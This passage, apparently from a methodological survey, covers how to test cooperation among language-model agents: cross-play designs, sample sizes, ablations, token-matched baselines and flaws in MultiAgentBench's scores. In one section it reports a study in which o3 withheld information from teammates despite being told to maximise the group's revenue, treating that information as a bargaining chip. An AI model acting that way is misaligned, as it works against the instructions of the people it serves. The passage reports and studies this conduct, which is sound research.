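The correction worked well in SocialGym, where He and colleagues had every model play every role against the others. They used each model's rating to predict its win rate against stronger, similar and weaker opponents, and 21 of the 25 predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual rate. This is good evidence that a model's overall rating did not depend much on its opponents. But the results are averaged over 18 games and whole groups of opponents, so a model could still do badly against a particular rival. They also don't measure the effect of teammates, because one model filled all the seats on each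 side.

Teammates do seem to matter in ALEM, the survival game of Tessera and colleagues. In the main test, each team consisted of three copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues compared these teams with people and with programs trained in the game itself. These are scores at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum:

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Joint tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programs after 100 million training steps | 12.2 | 5.6 |
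| Programs after 1 billion training steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, no training in the game | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemini did as well as programs that had trained for a billion steps. People scored higher, but almost entirely on ordinary tasks, and they were barely ahead on joint tasks. The people played only a small part of the game, so their score is not an upper limit.

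Tessera and colleagues then formed six mixed teams and compared each team's score with the average its three models had achieved when teamed with their own copies. All six did worse on joint tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. One team combined Gemini with two Gemma models. With their own copies, the three models had scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8% on joint tasks. Together they scored 5.0%, and 8.6% after all three changed roles, both below the weakest model's score with its own copies.

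These results are only suggestive. Five of the mixed teams played just ten games each, and the results of the six teams are not independent, because Gemini is in four of the teams and the largest Gemma model is in five.

In other games, mixed teams have scored between their members' self-play results. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of Grok 3 Mini into Hanabi teams with one to four copies of o4-mini. All-Grok teams had averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams 11.3, and the mixed teams generally scored between the two. In Davidson and colleagues' maze, mixed pairs also scored between the two models' self-play results. ALEM may be harder for mixed teams because many of its joint tasks need several agents to act in the same turn. Because the pattern differs between games, a tester can't calculate a mixed team's score from its members' self-play scores.

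### Unfamiliar players

In all three designs so far, developers can know in advance whom their agent will meet. Melting Pot, a set of tests for trained game-playing programs, was built to prevent this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the game, called the substrate, from the other players in it, called the background population. Developers may train in the game as much as they like, but their programs never meet the background players before the test. The score is the average reward of the tested players alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same rule.

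Leibo and colleagues vary how many seats the tested players fill:

- In resident mode they are the majority, and the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode they are the minority, and have to fit in with the habits of others.
- In universalisation mode, copies of a single program fill every seat, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

They use driverless cars to explain why this is needed. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive safely in both cases.

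The hidden players exposed weaknesses that self-play had missed. In self-play on two coordination games, programs trained to maximise the whole group's reward scored about as well as programs trained to maximise only their own. When the group-reward programs played with the hidden players, their scores dropped closer to those of a random player. They had trained only with cooperators, so players who defected could exploit them.

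The Concordia contest brought this design to language models. Smith and colleagues ran it for NeurIPS 2024 and published a paper on it in December 2025. The contest had five mixed-motive settings, all played in text: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance, and contestants on a reality show. A language model acted as game master and described what happened after each move.

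Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. During development, they could test on public scenarios and see their scores. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with new places, times and background players, in both resident and visitor modes. In resident mode, an entry fills most of the seats, so it can gain by recognising its own copies. Two entries tried this but finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the organisers' "rational agent" baseline.

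Raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable, so Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo. The cross-play final included the five best entries and the baseline.

| Entry | Elo in the evaluation (rank of 26) | Elo in the final (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
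| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The leader of the evaluation came last in the final, behind even the baseline. This is less surprising given that it led the eventual winner, which placed fourth in the evaluation, by only 24 points, a gap that means it should beat that agent only about 53% of the time. Unlike the evaluation, the final also measured how well each agent did among five specific rivals. Three other ranking methods, based on voting rules, put the former leader fourth instead of sixth but agreed on the first three places.

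The agents did poorly overall. They averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result in a scenario, and only five were clearly better than the baseline. They had the most trouble in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have fitted the public scenarios too closely. They give no figure for the drop. Their explanation is plausible, but participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could also have lowered scores.

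All the entries ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and entrants supplied only the harness around it. This was fair to teams with little money, and it meant that differences in rank came from the entrants' designs. But the shared model also made the finalists who met in cross-play less unfamiliar to one another. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text too, so a low score could reflect the model's weakness more than a lack of cooperation. The contest is therefore better evidence about harness designs in 2024 than about how well language models cooperate with unfamiliar models.

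### Too many line-ups to test

A full cross-play design quickly becomes too large. With six models, four seats and repeats allowed, there are C(9, 4) = 126 possible line-ups if the seats are interchangeable and 6⁴ = 1,296 if they differ. Two teams of two give 231 line-ups even if the teams, and the seats within each team, are interchangeable, because two copies of A against two copies of B is a different match from A and B against A and B.

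The tester therefore has to choose a sample, which should be balanced. The six models form 15 groups of four different models. Each model is in 10 of these groups, and any two models appear together in 6. If every group plays four games, rotating seats each time, the sample contains 60 games. Each model plays 40 of them, 10 in each seat.

With rotation alone, each model still plays directly after the same rival, so the tester should also shuffle the order from one block to the next. This plan leaves out line-ups with several copies of a model, so a tester who wants to know whether copies favour each other has to add some.

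### How many games are enough

Suppose four players compete and one wins, so that an average player wins 25% of games. A tester wants to know whether a new instruction changes a model's win rate by 5 percentage points. With *n* independent games under each condition and a win rate of about *p*, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For this, the difference *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and multiplying by the 2 in the formula gives roughly 16, so

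*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

With *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.05, this is 16 × 0.1875/0.0025 = 1,200 games per condition, or 2,400 in total. Halving the difference the tester wants to detect quadruples the number of games.

| Difference in win rate | Games per condition |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 75 |
| 10 points | 300 |
| 5 points | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 7,500 |

Few tests play close to the number of games in the lower rows. The *MINDGAMES* competition required at least 50 games per agent in Secret Mafia. With 50 games and win rates near 50%, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, although the organisers' rating system extracts more information from each game by accounting for opponents' strength. At the other extreme, *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) recommends 10,000 games per model.

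If a game is scored in points rather than wins, the tester replaces *p*(1 − *p*) with the variance of the score between games. Yang and colleagues played five games per team size in their survival game, but scores varied so much that reliably detecting the 118-point gap between teams of three and teams of six would take about 140.

Testing every line-up at this precision is impractical, since 126 line-ups with 1,200 games each come to 151,200 games. Pooling the line-ups takes far fewer games. Thirty of the 60-game blocks, or 1,800 games in total, give each of the six models 1,200 games. Comparing two of the models with each other takes about a fifth more games, because they often play in the same game, where a win for one rules out a win for the other. The pooled result is each model's average over many companions, so it doesn't show how a model does with any particular one.

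Fewer games are enough if the models differ widely. In a tournament by He and colleagues, 800 games, about a fifth of the total, gave almost the same overall ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.94. Their models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. Telling apart the best few models from the same year takes far more games.

### Paired starts and rotated seats

Part of the variation between games comes from luck in the starting position, such as a good hand of cards. A tester can remove much of this variation by playing both conditions from the same starting positions, as O'Neill and colleagues did in Cooperate to Compete, and comparing each pair of games that share a start.

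Suppose a tester plays 400 starts twice, once with a new instruction and once without it. The model wins both games from 50 starts, loses both from 250, wins only with the instruction from 60, and wins only without it from 40. The win rate is therefore 20/400, or 5 percentage points, higher with the instruction. The standard error of this difference is 3.1 points if the tester treats the results as 800 unrelated games. It falls to 2.5 points if the tester treats them as 400 pairs, because the 300 starts with the same outcome in both games no longer add noise. Without pairing, the tester would need about 50% more games to get the same precision.

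The gain from pairing depends on how much the start affects the result. In SocialGym's version of the television show *Survivor*, replaying a deal with the same models and seats changed the winner 73% of the time. If the six players were equally good and the start had no influence, the winner would change 83% of the time. Pairing would help little in that game because most of the variation in results arises during play.

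Assigning seats needs the same care, because a model that always moves first may win because of it. He and colleagues shuffled the seats in every game, and ratings from early and late seats gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93. But seats can matter a lot in other games, as speaking order did in Davidson and colleagues' maze.

A tester can combine the two methods by playing each start four times and moving each model one seat over between games, so every model gets the good hand once.

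### What counts as one game

The formula requires independent games, and it is easy to count too many observations as independent. If a model breaks a promise on turn 3, its ally may refuse to help for the next 40 turns. Those 40 refusals all result from one event, so they are not 40 times as much evidence as a single refusal.

The same applies to agents in the same game. When four teammates win or lose together, their four results count as one. Individual scores can carry more information, but not four times as much. If *m* agents play in each game and their scores have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent scores is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 300 games, four agents per game and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 scores are worth 1,200/2.5 = 480 independent ones.

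In SocialGym, each model played 1,012 competitive games, but He and colleagues drew about 3,700 comparisons from them by matching the model with every opponent in each game. A team of two against a team of four gives eight such comparisons, all with the same outcome. They calculated their margins of error by resampling the comparisons, which treats them as independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. Resampling whole games would correct this. A tester who plays several games from each start should resample the starts instead, keeping all the games from each start together.

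The teammates and opponents in a test are a sample, just as the games are. Suppose a model's true win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester uses five opponents. The average win rate then estimates how the model would do against new opponents with a standard error of at least 10/√5, or 4.5 points, no matter how many games are played. With 20 opponents, the minimum is 2.2 points. After a few hundred games against the same five opponents, it is usually better to play the remaining games against new ones.

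## Telling cooperation apart from individual ability

A team can fail because its members cannot do the task, fail to coordinate, or fail to cooperate. Suppose two agents have to lift a chest at the same moment. They score zero whether they don't know the command for lifting, they lift on different turns, or one of them is off collecting coins.

To find the cause, a tester can rerun the task with one of these obstacles removed.

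| Comparison | What changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | The agent has no teammates and only its own information | Whether the task needs a team at all |
| Single-agent coordinator | One agent has all the information and makes every decision | Whether the model can do the task when it has nobody to work with |
| Silent team | The same agents cannot send messages | What talking contributes |
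| Scripted helpers | A program plays the teammates and gives any help the agent asks for | Whether the agent can do its own part when help is certain |

Suppose three models each succeed in 40% of team games, with these invented results in two of the comparisons:

| Model | Normal team | Coordinator | Scripted helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| B | 40% | 85% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 85% | 80% |

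Model A is bad at the task itself. Model B can do the work but plans poorly with others, since it doesn't request the right things at the right time even when its partners always help. Model C does well when its partners always help, so its normal partners don't help enough.

### What the comparisons found in practice

Shu and colleagues ran several such comparisons in their online role-playing game, using Gemini 3 Flash.

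| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 5.7% |
| No messages, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles | 28.6% |
| Normal team | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that reads every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

These rates, except the normal team's, apparently come from the subset of 35 tasks, although the rate with a written plan fits 34 tasks better. On that subset, the normal team solved 19 tasks and the silent team solved 8, so messages clearly helped. The other differences are less certain. The team with a coordinating agent solved 21 tasks, only two more than the normal team, and the silent team solved about two fewer with a written plan than without one. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan get stuck when they can't revise it, which is plausible, but a difference of two tasks is too small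 to show it.

When a team does as well without messages as with them, the result may reflect the task more than the agents. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), agents searched for 35 victims and rescued them all in an average of 731 steps with messages and 718 without. Taking away the agents' memory raised the average to 1,062 steps. The agents didn't need to talk to do the search, so it couldn't test how well they communicate.

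The effect of removing part of an agent is easier to interpret when individual and joint work are scored separately. When Tessera and colleagues removed Gemini 3.1 Pro's written notes in ALEM, its score on joint tasks fell from 17.5% to 13.1%, while its score on ordinary tasks barely changed (13.8% to 13.6%). The notes therefore seem to have helped mainly with teamwork. Removing the model's reasoning lowered both scores, so that result is less informative about cooperation in particular.

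### A coordinator is not always the upper limit

The coordinator's score is not necessarily the best a team could achieve, even though the coordinator has all the information and nobody to disagree with. The coordinator did beat the separate agents in the shared-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a bomb-defusing game in which one player normally sees the bomb and the other has the manual. When one agent had both, most models improved, but Gemini got worse overall.

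Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, added a condition that helps to explain such results. Three agents had to divide ten jobs among themselves. Each saw its own resources and part of the shared ones, and a leader made the final decision. The researchers compared this team with a central agent that had all the information, and also with a team whose members all had the full information and still talked. These are the scores without calculation tools, as percentages of the best possible reward:

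| Model | Normal team | Central agent | Team with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The gap between the two teams shows how much dividing the information lowered the score, which was 34 points for DeepSeek and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap between the central agent and the fully informed team shows how much discussion added when no agent had facts to pass on. For GLM-4.7 this was 21 points, enough to make up for the divided information. In some cases, agents corrected each other's mistakes. However, the central agent answered only once, whereas the teams could talk for up to six rounds. Letting the central agent review its own answer six times would show whether it needed another agent or only a chance to check its work.

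### Where a message fails

When a message doesn't help, the sender may have left out what mattered, or the receiver may have missed it or understood it and still acted wrongly. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that had to choose the next step of a task with limited information. The small model worked alone, with a short message from a larger model that had more information, or with all of the larger model's information. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the small model chose both the right target and the right type of action.

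| Benchmark | Alone | With a message | With all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (working with code) | 63.3 | 77.5 | 29.4 |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9 | 65.3 | 90.3 |

In the coding test, the small model did much better with the stronger model's message than with the full information, which apparently overwhelmed it. In the tool test, the small model already did well alone, and the stronger model's message made it worse. A message from a copy of the small model did no harm in the tool test (91.7%, slightly above working alone) but didn't help in the coding test (56.5%), so a stronger sender isn't always better.

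To separate the sender's failures from the receiver's, Xie and colleagues gave the same saved message to different receivers, so any difference in the results had to come from the receivers. In some cases, a receiver correctly identified the target from the message but still took the wrong action. A tester can do the same with messages saved from a team game.

### Silencing one side at a time

In a game between teams, turning off all messages silences the rivals as well, as happened in the rerun of the tank game. A better test has four conditions, in which both teams can talk, only the tested team can, only its rivals can, or neither can. Suppose the tested team wins this often (the figures are invented):

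| | Rivals can talk | Rivals cannot talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested team can talk** | 48% | 66% |
| **Tested team cannot talk** | 30% | 50% |

A tester who ran only the games with the same rule for everyone would see 48% with messages and 50% without, and might conclude that talking is useless. In fact, being able to talk raises the tested team's win rate by 18 points when the rivals can talk (48 − 30) and by 16 when they can't (66 − 50). The rivals benefit about as much from their own messages, so silencing everyone removes two advantages that almost cancel out:

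48 − 50 = (48 − 30) − (50 − 30) = 18 − 20 = −2

If both teams are copies of one model and neither has a better starting position, the benefit of messages cancels out completely, so each side wins half the games with or without them, however valuable they are. Silencing everyone is still useful for other questions, such as whether talking increases the total food the teams gather.

Reliably detecting an 18-point increase in win rate from letting teammates talk takes about 120 games with talking and 120 without, according to the formula for comparing win rates. The tester should change nothing else, so a silent agent should see as much of its partner's moves as a talking one. If teams can also form alliances, the tester should control messages between teams separately, because they aren't part of either team's internal talk.

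A tester can also restrict what agents say. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes four versions of a two-agent sorting task, in which agents can volunteer what they know, share it when asked, do both, or say nothing. Comparing these versions shows whether a team does worse because its agents don't ask for information or don't volunteer it.

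### Talking in two-against-two Pokémon battles

Grabner (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment*, measured the value of communication between partners in a two-against-two game, as in doubles. Each player controls one Pokémon at a time. On its turn, an agent reads a summary of the battle and a list of legal moves. It can then send its partner a private message or choose a move, which its partner can see.

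In one battle, an agent planned to weaken one opponent and asked its partner to stun the other. The partner agreed and corrected a mistake about which attacks would work.

Both partners ran on Qwen3.8-27B and played against a simple program that maximizes damage. Each condition used the same seeded battles, and the agents played every draw of teams from both sides, so no condition had a better draw of Pokémon than another.

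| Condition | Win rate | Prompt tokens per battle |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk | 64% | 978,000 |
| One model controls both Pokémon | 54% | 450,000 |
| One message each | 52% | 654,000 |
| No talk | 42% | 259,000 |

Free talk beat silence by 22 points but took 3.8 times as many prompt tokens.

Grabner doesn't give the number of battles. All the published win rates are even percentages, which would fit 50 battles per condition, but this is a guess. With 50 battles, the 22-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, ignoring the matching between battles, so it is probably real. Differences of 10 or 12 points could easily be chance. That includes the 10-point lead over the single controller, which is the basis for Grabner's view that the gain comes from the conversation itself and not just from planning both moves together.

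The experiment used one model, and its scripted opponent cannot talk, so it covers only half of the four-condition test. Talking may help more or less against rivals who also coordinate. A team with free talk also won 74% of its battles against a team of smaller Qwen models. Rerunning those battles with each side silenced in turn would cover the missing conditions. Grabner is still separating the effect of talking from that of seeing the partner's move.

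### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed every good reason for agents not to share information. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public list shows who has what. Agents can ask for and send as much as they like without penalty, and the sender keeps its copy.

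The agent that submits a task earns $10,000, and the sender earns nothing. But the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, so an agent that follows its instructions should always share. A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes 204 tasks.

To separate inability from unwillingness, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sends all the necessary requests and the agents decide whether to answer. In the other, a program answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives the percentage of the 204 tasks that the agents completed, averaged over five runs.

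| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When its requests were always answered, o3 completed 95% of the tasks, so it understood the game. When it only had to respond to requests, it completed 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily when asked but was bad at asking and submitting.

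Even a little withholding sharply reduces task completion because each task needs four pieces. If every request has a 62% chance of an answer, about the rate for o3 when requests were automated, all four pieces arrive only 15% of the time (0.62⁴).

The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3. The researchers searched the notes for talk of withholding or bargaining and found it in 39% of o3's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no buying or selling.

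The evidence is much weaker for o3-mini, which the researchers also class as unwilling. Such language appeared in only 0.1% of its notes, and it answered 95% of requests in the normal game. When the program took over the requests, o3-mini also stopped submitting many tasks that were ready, a step that doesn't involve sharing. The large number of automatic requests may simply have confused it.

The claim in the title is also stronger than the results support. Across the eight models, general ability (measured by ratings from users' votes) had a correlation of only 0.16 with the number of tasks completed, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The example of o3 does show that a capable model can be a poor teammate.

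Yadav and colleagues then tried three fixes:

- explicit instructions to request everything needed, send what others ask for and submit at once;
- a bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent sends, a tenth of the value of a task;
- less visibility, which hides the other agents' earnings, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes.

These are the results on the same scale:

| Model | Normal game | Explicit instructions | Bonus | Less visibility |
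|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's result, as expected of an agent that can help but has no incentive to. But o3 was the only model that gained more from the bonus than from the instructions. GPT-5-mini, which also looked unwilling in the first experiment, gained more from the instructions. The instructions told agents to send information and explained how to organise their work, so they could help with either unwillingness or inability. A model's response to a fix is therefore weaker evidence of why it failed than the results of automating one side of the exchange.

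All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. In a game with rival teams, a tester should automate help only between teammates, because withholding information from a rival may be a good strategy.

### Matching the token budgets

Agents that talk to each other use more computation because they read and write more text, and a model can do better with more computation even when it has no partner. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore counts the tokens in each message once for writing and once for each teammate who reads it. A 200-token message counts as 400 tokens when sent to one partner and 800 when sent to three. Rereading the earlier conversation adds more.

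*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. In one set of published results, a single agent answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and five agents that debated got 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Debate appears to add 4.5 points when compared with a single agent, but it left the group 3.2 points less accurate than a simple vote.

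Across several published studies, the same analysis found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the team did not beat a vote among independent answers. Most of the studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these figures don't show how often this happens in general.

The rule that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes depends on the claim. To credit a gain to talking, the tester needs a comparison without talk that uses at least as many tokens. To reject the claim, it is enough to find one that does as well with no more tokens. For question answering, the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a debate is

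*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *K* agents talk for *T* rounds, each reading the others' latest messages, and *r* is the written share of the tokens in one independent answer. Suppose the question takes 600 tokens and an answer takes 200, so *r* is 0.25. Five agents debating for three rounds then use as many tokens as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 25 independent answers. A vote among five would be too cheap a comparison.

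To test whether the content of the messages matters, which equal budgets alone don't show, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used placebo messages taken from a different question and matched in length to the real ones. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each saw part of the evidence on a multiple-choice question. The evidence they all had favoured a wrong answer, and they could find the right one only by combining the rest.

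| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 agents without messages, with about the same tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Real debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Guessing among the four options | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debate scored 17 points higher than the vote, but a placebo debate with irrelevant messages scored even higher, so the gain doesn't show that the agents combined their evidence. The messages may have helped only by leading agents to abandon a wrong first choice. When an agent and its four partners had all chosen the wrong answer, the agent changed its answer 4% of the time after real messages and 63% of the time after placebo messages. The placebo debate also used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact.

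A single agent and a team with the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams under equal limits on thinking tokens, using questions that require several facts. With a limit of 1,000, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and debating teams 38.8%. But on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about half as much visible reasoning alone as it did in a chain of agents with the same limit. A tester has to record the tokens that each side actually used, including the tokens it read, which this study did not try to equalise.

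Some teams keep their advantage after this correction. In the grid games of Park and colleagues, groups of independent agents large enough to match the results of talking teams of three and five used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens, respectively.

In a game such as Pokémon, agents can't easily vote on a whole battle, but a tester can let the versions without talk use more tokens to think. To match free talk, the silent partners would need about 719,000 more prompt tokens per battle, and the single controller about 528,000. Both could use the extra tokens to reread the situation and revise their plans before each move. If the talking team still won more often than both, the extra reading would not explain its lead.

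## Scoring the team, the member and the rivalry

In a game between teams, a tester can score what each team achieved, how much each member contributed, and how each team did against its rivals. One of these scores can be high while another is low. For example, a relay team with one slow runner can set its own record and still finish last.

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, March 2025) uses several kinds of score side by side, which makes it a good source of examples. It has six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building a structure in Minecraft, finding the fault in a database, or writing software. In the other two, agents oppose each other in the hidden-role game Werewolf or in bargaining over a product. The five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models) are long out of date, so the results are now mainly useful for judging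 the scores themselves.

### What the team achieved

A task score measures the team's result, regardless of how the agents cooperated. It is most trustworthy when a program can check the result. In the Minecraft scenario, for example, the score is the share of blocks with the right type, position and orientation.

Even an exact task score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the database scenario, five agents each investigate one of five possible causes of a fault. The team then names two causes, and its answer counts as correct if either is the true one. Picking two causes at random would be correct 40% of the time. The five models scored 28.5%, 34%, 45%, 45% and 53%, so two of them did worse than guessing. With 50 cases, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so even the best score was less than two standard errors above 40%.

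Combining two results in one task score can also hide a disagreement between them. In Werewolf, the tested model plays the villagers against werewolves that always run on GPT-4o. The model's task score is the average of the percentage of the day's tasks the villagers complete, such as voting out a werewolf, and the percentage of full games they win.

| Model | Daily tasks completed | Full games won | Task score |
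|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.4% | 3.2% | 19.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 9.2% | 15.7 |

Llama has the better task score, although GPT-3.5 won more games. The win rates correspond to about three wins for Llama and eight for GPT-3.5, so the difference in wins could be chance. But the last column alone doesn't show that the two halves of the score rank the models in opposite order.

### Milestones

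Milestones give a team credit for partial progress. In MultiAgentBench, a language model watches the agents work, notes each milestone they reach and lists the agents who contributed to it. If there are *N* agents and *M* milestones, and agent *j* contributed to *nⱼ* of them, the agent's individual score is *nⱼ*/*M*. The overall key performance indicator, or KPI, is the average of these scores:

KPI = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n_N*) / (*N* · *M*)

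Suppose five agents each finish one of five milestones. Each agent scores 1/5, so the KPI is 0.2, even though the team has completed all the work.

The formula is easier to understand in two parts. If the team reaches *m* milestones, and each has *c* contributors on average, the numbers *nⱼ* add up to *c* · *m*. The KPI is then

KPI = (*m*/*M*) × (*c*/*N*)

The left part measures progress, and the right part measures how many agents worked on the same thing. With five agents and all five milestones reached, the KPI depends only on the right part:

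| How the agents worked | Contributors per milestone | KPI |
|---|---|---|
| Each finished one milestone alone | 1 | 0.2 |
| One agent did everything and four did nothing | 1 | 0.2 |
| All five worked on every milestone | 5 | 1.0 |

The KPI therefore gives a team that divides its work sensibly the same score as a team with four idle members, and it gives the highest score to a team whose members all work on everything.

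This affects the benchmark's finding that the KPI fell as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of agents in the research scenario from one to three, five and seven. They attributed the fall to the growing complexity of working together. But adding agents lowers *c*/*N* unless the number of contributors per milestone grows just as fast, and it can't, because they instruct the judge to list only the two or three main contributors to each milestone. A perfect team of three can score 1, but a perfect team of five can score at most 0.6 and a perfect team of seven at most 0.43.

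The average task score rose gradually in the same experiment, which also suggests that the larger teams weren't doing worse work. The fall in the KPI may be partly real, but readers can't tell without the share of milestones each team reached. Reporting *m*/*M* on its own would measure progress, and a separate count of contributors would show how the agents divided the work.

The choice of milestones can also distort the score. In the research scenario, a team reaches a milestone by answering five set questions about its proposal, or by significantly improving its earlier answers. A poor first draft leaves more room for improvement, so a weak team could collect more milestones than a strong one. A fixed list of things the final proposal must contain would avoid this.

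### Judged coordination

To score coordination, Zhu and colleagues had a language model rate the agents' communication and planning from 1 to 5. They averaged the two ratings and multiplied the result by 20. These are the results in Minecraft:

| Model | Coordination score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.00 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.00 | 9.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.50 | 33.60 |
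| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.40 | 6.12 |

Llama-3.1-70B had the best coordination score but built almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues traced this failure to the model's commands, fewer than half of which the game could execute. It could execute almost all of the commands from the two GPT models.

Both scores could be right, since agents can make a good plan together and then fail to carry it out. A separate coordination score is useful because it can show this. But the judge may also have given high scores to text that only sounded cooperative. It rated planning from just the agents' profiles and plans, with no independent record of what they built. In one Minecraft transcript that the researchers give as a bad example, two agents repeatedly offer to help each other design some blocks, in nearly the same words, but neither starts.

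Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score, because the same model came first on both in three scenarios. Their results show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. In the database and coding scenarios, the model with the best task score had the lowest coordination score of the five models.

The researchers also compared the judge with people, but only in Werewolf. Six annotators rated 60 games, two per game. The researchers report that people's average communication ratings differed from the judge's by at most 0.38 points. However, GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.61 from people and 3.00 from the judge, a difference of 0.61. That is large given that the human averages for all five models lie between 2.62 and 3.94. People ranked GPT-4o-mini third for communication, while the judge ranked it joint last.

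Anyone using the benchmark today should also check the software. MASEval's *MultiAgentBench*, a later version for a general testing library, uses a copy of the original code with bugs fixed. Its developers have not tested the Minecraft scenario or validated their results against the original.

### Tracing which actions helped

A judge can give more consistent answers to a narrow factual question than to a request for a rating. Shu and colleagues used this idea to score the teams of specialists in AgentWorld. Their measure, causal collaboration effectiveness, is the share of all the team's actions that helped to complete the task. They find these actions by working backwards:

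1. A language model identifies the action that completed the task, such as the wizard's crafting of the magic staff.
2. It looks at one round at a time, from the last to the first, and decides which actions made an already marked action possible. The woodworker's sticks made the staff possible, and the lumberjack's logs made the sticks possible.
3. The score is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions, including messages.

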